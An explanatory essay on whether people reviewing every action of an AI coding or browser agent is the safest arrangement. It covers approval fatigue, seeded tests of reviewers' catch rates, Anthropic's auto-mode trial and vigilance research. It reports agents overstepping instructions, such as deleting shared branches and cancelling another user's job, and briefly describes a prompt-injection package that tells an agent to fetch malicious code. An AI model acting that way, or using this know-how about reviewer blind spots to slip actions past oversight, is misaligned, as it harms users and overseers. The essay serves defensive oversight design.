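# Is human review of every AI action the safest arrangement?

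## What reviewing every AI action means and why it is assumed to be safest

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. If someone asks for help with a faulty program, a chatbot suggests a fix, while an agent opens the files, changes them, runs the program and perhaps publishes the result. Some of these steps are hard or impossible to undo, so a common safeguard is to have a person review actions before they take effect. Under full review, a person must approve every action, while under selective review, a person sees only some actions, chosen by a rule, a risk estimate or chance.

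The usual name for this safeguard is "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three older fields: aviation, where the person had to prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person had to authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses served as training material. Industry and policymakers now commonly recommend it, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This support can easily lead to the belief that approving every action is the safest possible arrangement, and that anything less sacrifices safety to reduce cost.

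### What the person sees

The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a typical permission prompt, which appears when the agent is about to run a project's tests. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The person can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands like this one; yes, and switch to automatic checking; or no. If the person answers with a plain yes, the agent runs the command and continues. A plain no stops the agent, but if the person adds a reason, the agent receives it and keeps working.

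When a user answers "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves a rule that lets matching commands in that project run without a prompt, including in later sessions. Even without such rules, it runs commands that only read, such as listing a folder or searching a file, without asking. Anthropic's guide to its permission modes describes Manual mode as the one that "reviews every action", but also says that it asks before *most* actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so review of literally every action is rarer than the description suggests.

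In some products, the agent itself has to recognise when to request confirmation. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a browser agent that OpenAI trained to do this before it finalises a purchase, sends an email or otherwise changes something in the world. In one example, the agent has selected every email under a label and requests confirmation before deleting them. If the model fails to do so, the person gets no chance to refuse. In Claude Code, by contrast, the surrounding software enforces the permission rules, whatever the model does.

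An approval prompt also limits which errors the reviewer can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot spot an error in the details of a later command. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the reviewer is being notified and can no longer prevent the action.

### One hundred actions, two of them harmful

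Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day and 2 of them are harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives realistic examples of such actions from an internal incident log, in which the agent was trying to help. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and it started deleting the copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

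In this example, the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 2%. One reviewer checks every action, so her review load, the number of items she handles in a session or a day, is 100. Of the two harmful actions, she stops the branch deletion and approves the job cancellation. Her catch rate, the share of harmful actions put before her that she stops, is therefore 50%, and her miss rate, the share she lets through, is also 50%. She also stops one harmless, authorised action by mistake, which is called a false block. Her approval rate, the share of all reviewed actions that she approves, is 98%.

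That last number reveals very little, as a comparison with three other reviewers makes plain.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | False blocks | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 2 of 2 | 0 of 98 | 98% | 100% |
| The one above | 1 of 2 | 1 of 98 | 98% | 50% |
| Wrong both times | 0 of 2 | 2 of 98 | 98% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 2 | 0 of 98 | 100% | 0% |

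Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company reads as a sign that many click by reflex. That may well be so, but if 2% of actions should be refused, a flawless reviewer would approve 98%. The approval rate alone therefore can't establish rubber-stamping (approving without examining) or approval fatigue (the decline in attention that follows many approval requests).

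One way to get that evidence is a seeded test, in which someone places known harmful items among the real ones and counts how many the reviewer stops. Another is a random audit, in which someone closely examines a random sample of past actions to estimate how many harmful ones got through. Small audits can easily miss rare harmful actions. If only 2 actions in 100 are harmful, a random sample of 20 will include neither of them nearly two-thirds of the time. The same measures apply to an automated checker, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions.

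Under selective review, a reviewer's catch rate leaves out the harmful actions that never reach her. Suppose a rule sends her 30 of the 100 actions, including only one of the two harmful ones, and she stops it. Her catch rate is 100%, but half the harmful actions went ahead. A fair comparison of two arrangements therefore uses the share of all harmful actions that reviewers stop, which is the share that reach a reviewer multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer stops.

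All of this assumes that people agree on which actions are harmful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic, one strict about compliance) and label 125 coding actions. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Overall agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Turan chose mostly hard cases and used no human reviewers, so the figure doesn't estimate how often people would disagree. The disagreement is still a reason to settle which actions count as harmful before measuring how accurately reviewers identify them.

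There is little data on how often real agents take harmful actions. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, it found 13 errors. A user could easily have reversed 8 of them. The other 5 included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Since a task usually takes many actions, the share of harmful actions would have been well below 13%.

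### Three claims inside one assumption

"Full review is safest" can mean at least three things, and they need different kinds of support.

The claim that reviewing every AI action is safest can mean that a perfect, tireless reviewer can only help. This is true by definition, because a reviewer who catches every harmful action they are shown, however many actions they review, stops as many harmful actions as possible when shown everything. Evidence about real reviewers can't refute the claim in this sense, and nothing about how they perform follows from it.

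The claim that full review is safest can also mean that real reviewers stop the most harm when they see every action. Whether this is true depends on how people behave. Each extra action sent to a reviewer might be a harmful one that she would otherwise never have seen, but it also takes some of her attention. If the share of harmful actions she catches falls far enough as her load grows, reviewing everything stops fewer of them than reviewing a well-chosen selection would. Turan describes two guards for the same agent, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. Turan expects most people to call the second guard safer, because they picture every check as independent and equally reliable. But by the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer may be clicking "approve" out of habit. In Turan's simulation, which uses an assumed fatigue curve, safety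 peaks somewhere below full review. This shows that the intuition can be wrong, but not whether it is wrong for real reviewers.

The third meaning is that full human review is the right upper benchmark for judging other safeguards. This is also an empirical claim, and it can be false even if people stop more harm by reviewing every action than by reviewing only some, because an automated checker might stop more than either. The claim also doesn't specify whether the benchmark is review by experts with time to think or by ordinary users in the middle of their work.

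The trouble comes when the certainty of the claim about perfect reviewers rubs off on the other two.

### Where the assumption appears

This assumption is clearest in products that asked for approval by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an announcement from March 2026, explained that Claude Code asked for approval for every file write and shell command, and called this "a safe default". The company's engineering article also says that asking "keeps users safe", but immediately turns to approval fatigue. The Model Context Protocol (2024), a specification for connecting AI models to outside tools, recommends always having a human "with the ability to deny tool invocations". That is weaker than full review, since a person can be able to refuse without having to approve each step.

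Anthropic has since changed its position, announcing in August 2026 that an automated checker would become the default on most of its paid plans. The evidence it cited included a trial with 1,053 paid testers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Anthropic used careful human review as a benchmark when it first judged that checker. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the checker missed 17%. The engineering article calls this a substantial improvement for someone who had been running the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The second comparison depends on the reviewer being careful, and the article gives no miss rate for careful reviewers. By August the company was comparing the checker with "an average user clicking through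 prompts", a lower standard that a safeguard could meet while still falling short of careful review.

Frameworks that rank agents by autonomy encourage the assumption more quietly. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, discussed below, traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. In a recent version for AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, five levels follow the role of the user:

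1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent hits an obstacle or reaches a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can watch and can switch the agent off, and nothing more.

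The essay counts an agent that must consult its user before each action as having low autonomy, however capable it is. Its "approver" level does not match full review. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a governance proposal, separates levels by approval more directly. At its level A2, an agent may take a consequential action only after a person or an equivalent outside check confirms it, and at A3 it may act alone within set bounds.

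A reader can easily assume that the lowest level of such a scale is the safest. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) comes close to that view, adopting the five user roles and asking for stricter controls as autonomy rises. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes its levels without recommending the lowest. It argues that an agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to do something dangerous carries a similar risk to one that needs no approval, which is a reason not to read the levels as degrees of safety. It also acknowledges that a person's intervention can make the result worse when the material is too complex for the person to follow.

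Evaluations assume that human review works when they measure how often an agent asks for confirmation but not how often the person catches the mistake. OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks and found that, on average, it asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. The company also reported that its measures against model mistakes, chiefly these confirmations, cut the risk by about 90%. But the 92% doesn't measure how often a person then noticed the mistake. If asking were the only safeguard and both figures covered the same actions, people would have had to catch about 98% of the mistakes shown to them. OpenAI does not claim that they did; it says that the user "has a chance to intervene". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the same kind of measure for a later agent, which scored 91% overall and at least 99.9% for financial transactions, high-stakes messages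 and changes to permissions.

An evaluation's results can depend heavily on how reliable it assumes the human reviewer to be. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether a company's agent is reliable enough to use, sets the success rate of human review at 0.90 in its main analysis. Lowering that rate to 0.80, with no change to the agents, raised the average share of cases that people had to review by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At the lower rate, 311 of 496 policies for dividing cases between agent and reviewer qualified only by sending every case to a person. The method keeps the success rate constant however many cases the reviewer receives, so it does not account for fatigue.

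### Signs of strain

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They say that to judge a single request properly before clicking "yes", an approver has to assess it as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects, and keep track of the agent's goal, plan and past actions.

The 2026 consensus report from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that approving each action is already hard to sustain and becomes impossible once agents carry out long and complex chains of action. It recommends that people decide at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Part of its evidence comes from submissions to a US government consultation. Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argued for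 sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. These companies sell agents and gain from fewer interruptions, which is a reason to want measurements as well as their testimony.

### What someone choosing an arrangement has to find out

The answers depend on the agent, the reviewers and the work, and each question builds on the ones before it.

1. What share of harmful actions do the reviewers stop at present?
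2. Why do they miss the others: too many requests, too little information on the screen, or too little knowledge of the task?
3. How many items can one person properly examine in a session or a day?
4. What evidence would distinguish a real examination from a rubber stamp?
5. Given those numbers, does full review stop more harmful actions than selective review would?
6. If it does not, which actions should a person see, and what should the screen show?
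7. What checks the actions that no person sees, and how large must a random audit be to reveal what got through?
8. Which actions could do so much damage that a person should approve every one of them anyway?

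## Measuring how many harmful actions reviewers catch

An approval rate is the cheapest figure to collect, because the software already logs every yes and no, but three of the reviewers compared earlier shared a rate of 98% with catch rates of 100%, 50% and 0%. That can happen because the refusals in a log mix harmful actions that the reviewer caught with false blocks:

share refused = (base rate × catch rate) + (share of actions that are harmless × share of those stopped by mistake)

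When reviewers refuse 3% of requests, this equation gives only an upper limit on the share of harmful actions they catch. If we know from another source that 10% of the actions are harmful, reviewers catch at most 30% of them. If 3% or fewer are harmful, reviewers could be catching anywhere from none to all of them.

Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported an approval rate in Claude Code of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. Either growing inattention or a better agent that proposes fewer bad commands would explain the rise. The company also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read some of what they see. But a person may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show how many commands users should refuse.

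### How to run a seeded test

A seeded test avoids this problem because the tester supplies the harmful actions and knows how many there were.

1. Collect harmful actions, ideally from the organisation's own incidents, and have several people agree that a reviewer should refuse each one.
2. Present each as an ordinary approval request, and make sure that approving it runs nothing.
3. Place these requests at random points among real ones, early in some sessions and late in others, and keep them rare.
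4. Record every decision, how long it took and where in the session it came, for harmless requests as well as harmful ones.
5. Divide the number of seeded items that reviewers stopped by the number they saw, and calculate a confidence interval, the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well.

The share of harmful actions that reviewers catch can depend heavily on which actions are tested. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) reports on a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under a time limit. Across 409,000 decisions, players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine, but 35% of those that went outside the task, such as one that reads stored cloud credentials. They did worst on "npm run analyze", a routine-looking command that runs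 whatever script the project has stored under that name. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address, but 64.7% of players approved the command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of harm by agents and counts 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A test made up only of blatantly harmful commands would therefore overstate the catch rate. Using commands that nobody could judge from the screen would understate it, because the misses would reflect the prompt's design rather than the reviewer's performance. The harmful commands planted in a fair test are ones that a careful person could refuse using the information available at that moment.

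The catch rate also depends on how often seeded actions appear. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players, who knew to look for them, caught roughly two-thirds. Time pressure may have lowered that figure, but knowing to look for threats and seeing so many of them probably raised it. Someone whose agent misbehaves once a week works in very different conditions.

The spacing between seeds is easier to overlook. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. In others, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the error. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after one of these visible failures, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.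 Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a tester who places two seeds close together may overestimate how many harmful actions reviewers usually catch, because noticing the first can make them more alert to the second.

The record should include harmless requests, because a reviewer can catch every threat by refusing everything. In the game, 35.2% of players caught all the threats they saw, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one ordinary command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time.

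Small tests measure catch rates imprecisely. A reviewer who stops 5 of 10 seeded actions has a catch rate of 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 76%. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 28 of the 71 hidden-defect tasks, or 39%, with an interval of roughly 29% to 51%. (That treats the 71 as independent, although nearly every participant contributed two.) These intervals account only for sampling error. With 409,000 decisions, the game has almost no sampling error, but its catch rate could still be far from that of people at work.

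When a decision has no agreed right answer, a tester can't plant a harmful action, but can randomise the agent's advice and see whether people follow it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with a coding agent and chose the option it had been randomly assigned to favour 86% of the time. Analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it no more than about half the time. This means the agent was largely making their choices, though the choices weren't necessarily bad, since more than one option may have been reasonable.

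### The trial with 1,053 testers

The seeded test with the biggest practical consequences so far is the trial behind Anthropic's change of default in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

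The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the checker allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

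The testers added very little to the checker. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone. The testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that the checker let through.

The human catch rate was 13.6%, with a 95% interval of 11.5% to 15.7%. The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone tends to move a result, is the square root of 0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053, or about 0.0106. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives 2.1 percentage points on either side. The Wilson method, which is more dependable for small samples or extreme rates, gives 11.6% to 15.8%. If the true rate under these conditions were even 20%, chance couldn't explain a result this low.

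Anthropic also reports that testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The company doesn't give the number of testers behind either figure. If as few as 200 people saw the command late, the confidence interval around 5% would be about 3% to 9%, still well short of 17%. But each tester saw only one swapped command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. If the command's position was random, fatigue or habit is the natural explanation. If it depended on how many prompts a tester got through, people who click quickly would be overrepresented among the late cases. The announcement doesn't explain how the company chose the position.

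### What the trial supports

People hired to code in a test environment approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they were shown. How well this result applies to people at work depends on several features of the study's design.

Anthropic's testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read the prompts than someone who could lose a database. One participant interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues reported putting in less effort than for serious work because the tasks felt low-stakes, and many of Anthropic's testers may have felt the same. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than the incidents in which an agent picks the wrong branch or job.

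Because each person received only one seed, nobody could learn from the first dangerous command to watch for the next, and the 1,053 results are independent of one another. But the trial therefore gives no catch rate for any individual. A rate of 13.6% could come from nearly everyone catching about one command in seven, or from a careful minority who would catch almost all of them and a majority who would catch none. The difference matters when choosing who should review an agent's work, because if careful reviewers exist, it is worth finding them.

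A more serious omission in the comparison with the checker is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the checker blocked harmless actions in the trial. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The announcement also doesn't list the harmful commands planted in the trial. If Anthropic chose them from the categories the checker is designed to stop, which are actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, the test favored the checker. The checker missed 11% of the harmful commands in this trial, compared with 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach described earlier.

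Anthropic was also changing its product based on the result, and it wanted agents that run for hours without stopping to ask for approval. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which adds credibility, but Anthropic chose the trial's design and decided what to publish. The result would be more convincing if a group with no product to sell repeated the trial using people's own projects.

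None of this comes close to closing the gap, though. To match the checker's score, people at work would need having something at stake to raise their catch rate more than sixfold. The trial didn't include careful, trained reviewers, so it doesn't show how well they would do. The company also acknowledges that the checker doesn't eliminate risk.

Published responses have mostly accepted the finding about human reviewers. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, agreed in August 2026 that asking humans to confirm every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the checker would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the claim that the product now withstands prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions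 tell the agent to take the routine-looking step of fetching a second, malicious package before running its tests. scalex.dev welcomed the change of default too, and recommended tighter limits on what an agent can reach because of the same 11%. When Anthropic updated its announcement in October, it extended the checker to more of its apps but did not address these points.

### Harm in real sessions

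The same announcement also reports a comparison from real use, separate from the trial. In May and June 2026, Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated checker. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

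These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that 10,000 sessions ran in each mode and that exactly 6 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, along with enough others to total 95 manual sessions and 250 in the other mode, the results would be 6 in 95 (6.3%) and 6 in 250 (2.4%), even though the two modes were equally safe. The flagging could just as well have hidden part of a real difference. To tell whether either happened, one would need to know how many sessions ran in each mode and how many of them the company flagged.

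Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval on because their work touches live systems, where a mistake is more likely to be rated a 7. Manual approval doesn't guarantee that a person saw every action. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The checker's mode sets such broad rules aside, so part of the difference may come from commands that no person reviewed. Unlike the trial, the comparison covers real projects and real damage, but it is of little use for measuring how many harmful actions people catch, because it leaves out the ones they stopped.

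### Airport screening

Airports have run seeded tests on their staff for decades, and the idea is older. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* quotes a 1964 remark by Broadbent that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, which displays false images of guns and other dangerous items at random among the X-rays of passengers' bags and records how screeners respond.

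The false images typically go into 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. The images are meant to measure screeners' performance and, by making threats less rare, to counter people's tendency to miss things they rarely see. An employer who used this method for agent approvals would get both effects at once, and the resulting catch rate would apply only to reviewers who know that planted requests are coming.

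*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examines how many planted images are needed to judge one airport screener. It analyses about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Reliability here is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. A level of 0.7 is the usual minimum for a first indication. For decisions with consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended level is at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

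The Spearman–Brown formula gives the extra testing this requires. If a test has reliability r, one k times as long has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). If a 100-image test has a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390. Someone who reviews 100 agent actions a day, three of them seeded, would need almost seven working weeks to see 100 seeded actions. A team of ten would see that many in four days, but the results would measure only the team's performance as a whole. If people who approve agents' actions differ from one another about as much as screeners do, a manager can measure a group fairly soon but should wait longer before judging an individual.

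Planted images can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items projected inside a bag. Similarly, if a command planted to test a reviewer has nothing to do with the agent's task, the reviewer may refuse it because it is odd, without noticing that it is dangerous. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommended using a large library of items that represent the real threats and accounting for how difficult each item is to see.

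The most important check is whether people who do well on planted items also catch real ones. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned to compare airport screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real and fictional threats. Buser and colleagues found that screeners' scores on planted images predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier comparison had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another, so the evidence for a link is recent and comes largely from one airport. Nobody appears to have tested for the same link in people who approve an agent's commands.

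Screeners typically catch 80% to 90% of planted images, far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's trial, so people who look for rare threats all day evidently don't always have low catch rates. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the images and commands differ in difficulty. Working conditions also differ. Screeners are trained and certified, know to expect planted threats, learn at once whether they were right, and at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position after about 20 minutes. But CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes planted-image data in which detection fell by 2% after ten minutes under a high workload and then declined faster.

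### Warning signs in the logs

Seeded tests take effort, so a team will want to know where to look first. The most useful sign in an ordinary log is review time that doesn't rise with complexity. A reviewer who spends two seconds on a folder listing and two seconds on a long chain of commands has probably read neither. The team should compare each reviewer's times with that person's other decisions, because some people read faster than others.

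Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent longer on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes), although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Amount of typing, cursor movement, heart measurements and eye movements did not reliably distinguish success from failure. Confidence didn't either, since participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with their own usual rating.

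Review time can be a misleading measure of scrutiny if it includes waiting. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The code probably sat in a queue for much of that time. Meanwhile, comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to the latest.

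Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the same projects did not become more lenient towards code written by humans. But they did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve better code more often and comment on it less. They also suggest a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals, but careful reviewers can produce such runs too. If 3% of actions deserve refusal, a flawless reviewer still has about a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row. A run of 200 would be more suspicious, because the chance falls to about 1 in 440.

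## Why people miss harmful actions when they review everything

Reviewers may miss a harmful command because their attention has drifted, because they never understood the command, or because they turned the prompts off. A break may help with the first problem but not the other two, so a manager who knows only that reviewers catch one harmful command in seven doesn't know what to change. Psychologists have studied most of the likely causes for decades, mainly in people who watch radar screens, X-ray images or cockpit instruments. It is less clear how far their findings apply to people who approve an agent's commands.

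### Attention falls with time on task

In 1943, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its trained and motivated radar operators were missing German submarines, and missing more of them the longer they had been on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test that imitated the radar. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank white dial in regular steps and reported its rare double jumps. In the results Mackworth published in 1948, detection fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the early drop at about 10% and adds that in later experiments at least half of the eventual loss came within 15 minutes.

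Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about what declines. Observers might become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop attending for a few seconds at a time. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the debate through 75 years of research. Two papers published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that observers became worse at telling signals from the background across a wide range of tasks. Critics later showed that part of this loss could be a statistical artefact, because when people make almost no false reports, growing reluctance to report a signal looks the same in the data as a declining ability to detect it. Klein and Feltmate think several explanations are partly right.

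The vigilance decrement is well known, but it may matter less for approval prompts. Mackworth's signal was brief, while a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Klein and Feltmate cite psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view. A reviewer is unlikely to overlook the prompt itself, but she can easily answer it without taking in the command. The classic decrement better describes what happens when someone watches an agent's log scroll past.

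According to the National Academies, people detect signals less accurately and more slowly when harmless background events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Routine commands are background events, so a reviewer who must check more of them per hour will probably be worse at catching harmful ones.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on the observer's performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the loss. Airport screeners in the United States work at the X-ray machine for at most 30 minutes at a time, although Speed, Silva and colleagues report in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* that the origin of that limit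 is unclear. Short sessions with interruptions are a sensible default for someone who monitors agents continuously.

### People miss rare targets more often

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people searched cluttered pictures a little like those at a baggage checkpoint. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of them did.

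Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons. It assumes that every item a reviewer examines arouses some amount of suspicion. Harmful items arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so she needs a threshold above which she refuses. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average harmful item and the average harmless one, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of item, we can calculate both quantities from her record:

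d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-block rate)

threshold = −z(false-block rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The false-block rate is the share of harmless items the reviewer refuses, and the threshold is measured upward from the average harmless item.

A replication in Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* gives figures for these equations. Participants looked for a tool among up to 18 everyday objects, and the experimenters varied how often a tool was present. The last two columns here were calculated with the equations from the group averages for the ten people who could not correct their answers.

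| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 2.46 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 2.85 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 3.24 |

The false-alarm rate in the last row is based on only about six errors, so the close match in d′ is partly luck. Still, the participants seem to have been just as able to tell tools from other objects when tools were rare. They wanted more evidence before reporting one. Fleck and Mitroff had warned them against getting into the habit of automatically answering "no target" and told them that missing a tool was as serious as missing a weapon at an airport.

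*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern, with a large shift in the threshold and no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which often means that weak results went unpublished, so the true shift is probably smaller than the paper's average.

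Raising the threshold when targets are rare isn't foolish in itself. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible should refuse an action when

(how many times likelier the evidence is if the action is harmful) > (harmless share ÷ harmful share) × (cost of a false block ÷ cost of a miss)

If 2% of actions are harmful and missing a harmful action is as bad as blocking a harmless one, an approver should block an action only when the evidence is more than 49 times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, that threshold falls to about 0.5, and she should block even when the evidence leans slightly towards harmless. The second case is usually the relevant one when a false block loses a few seconds and a miss loses a database. But her threshold may still rise when harmful actions are rare, because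 she sees all day how rare they are and doesn't see the database she could lose.

Even experts miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Later research found the same effect in trained airport screeners.

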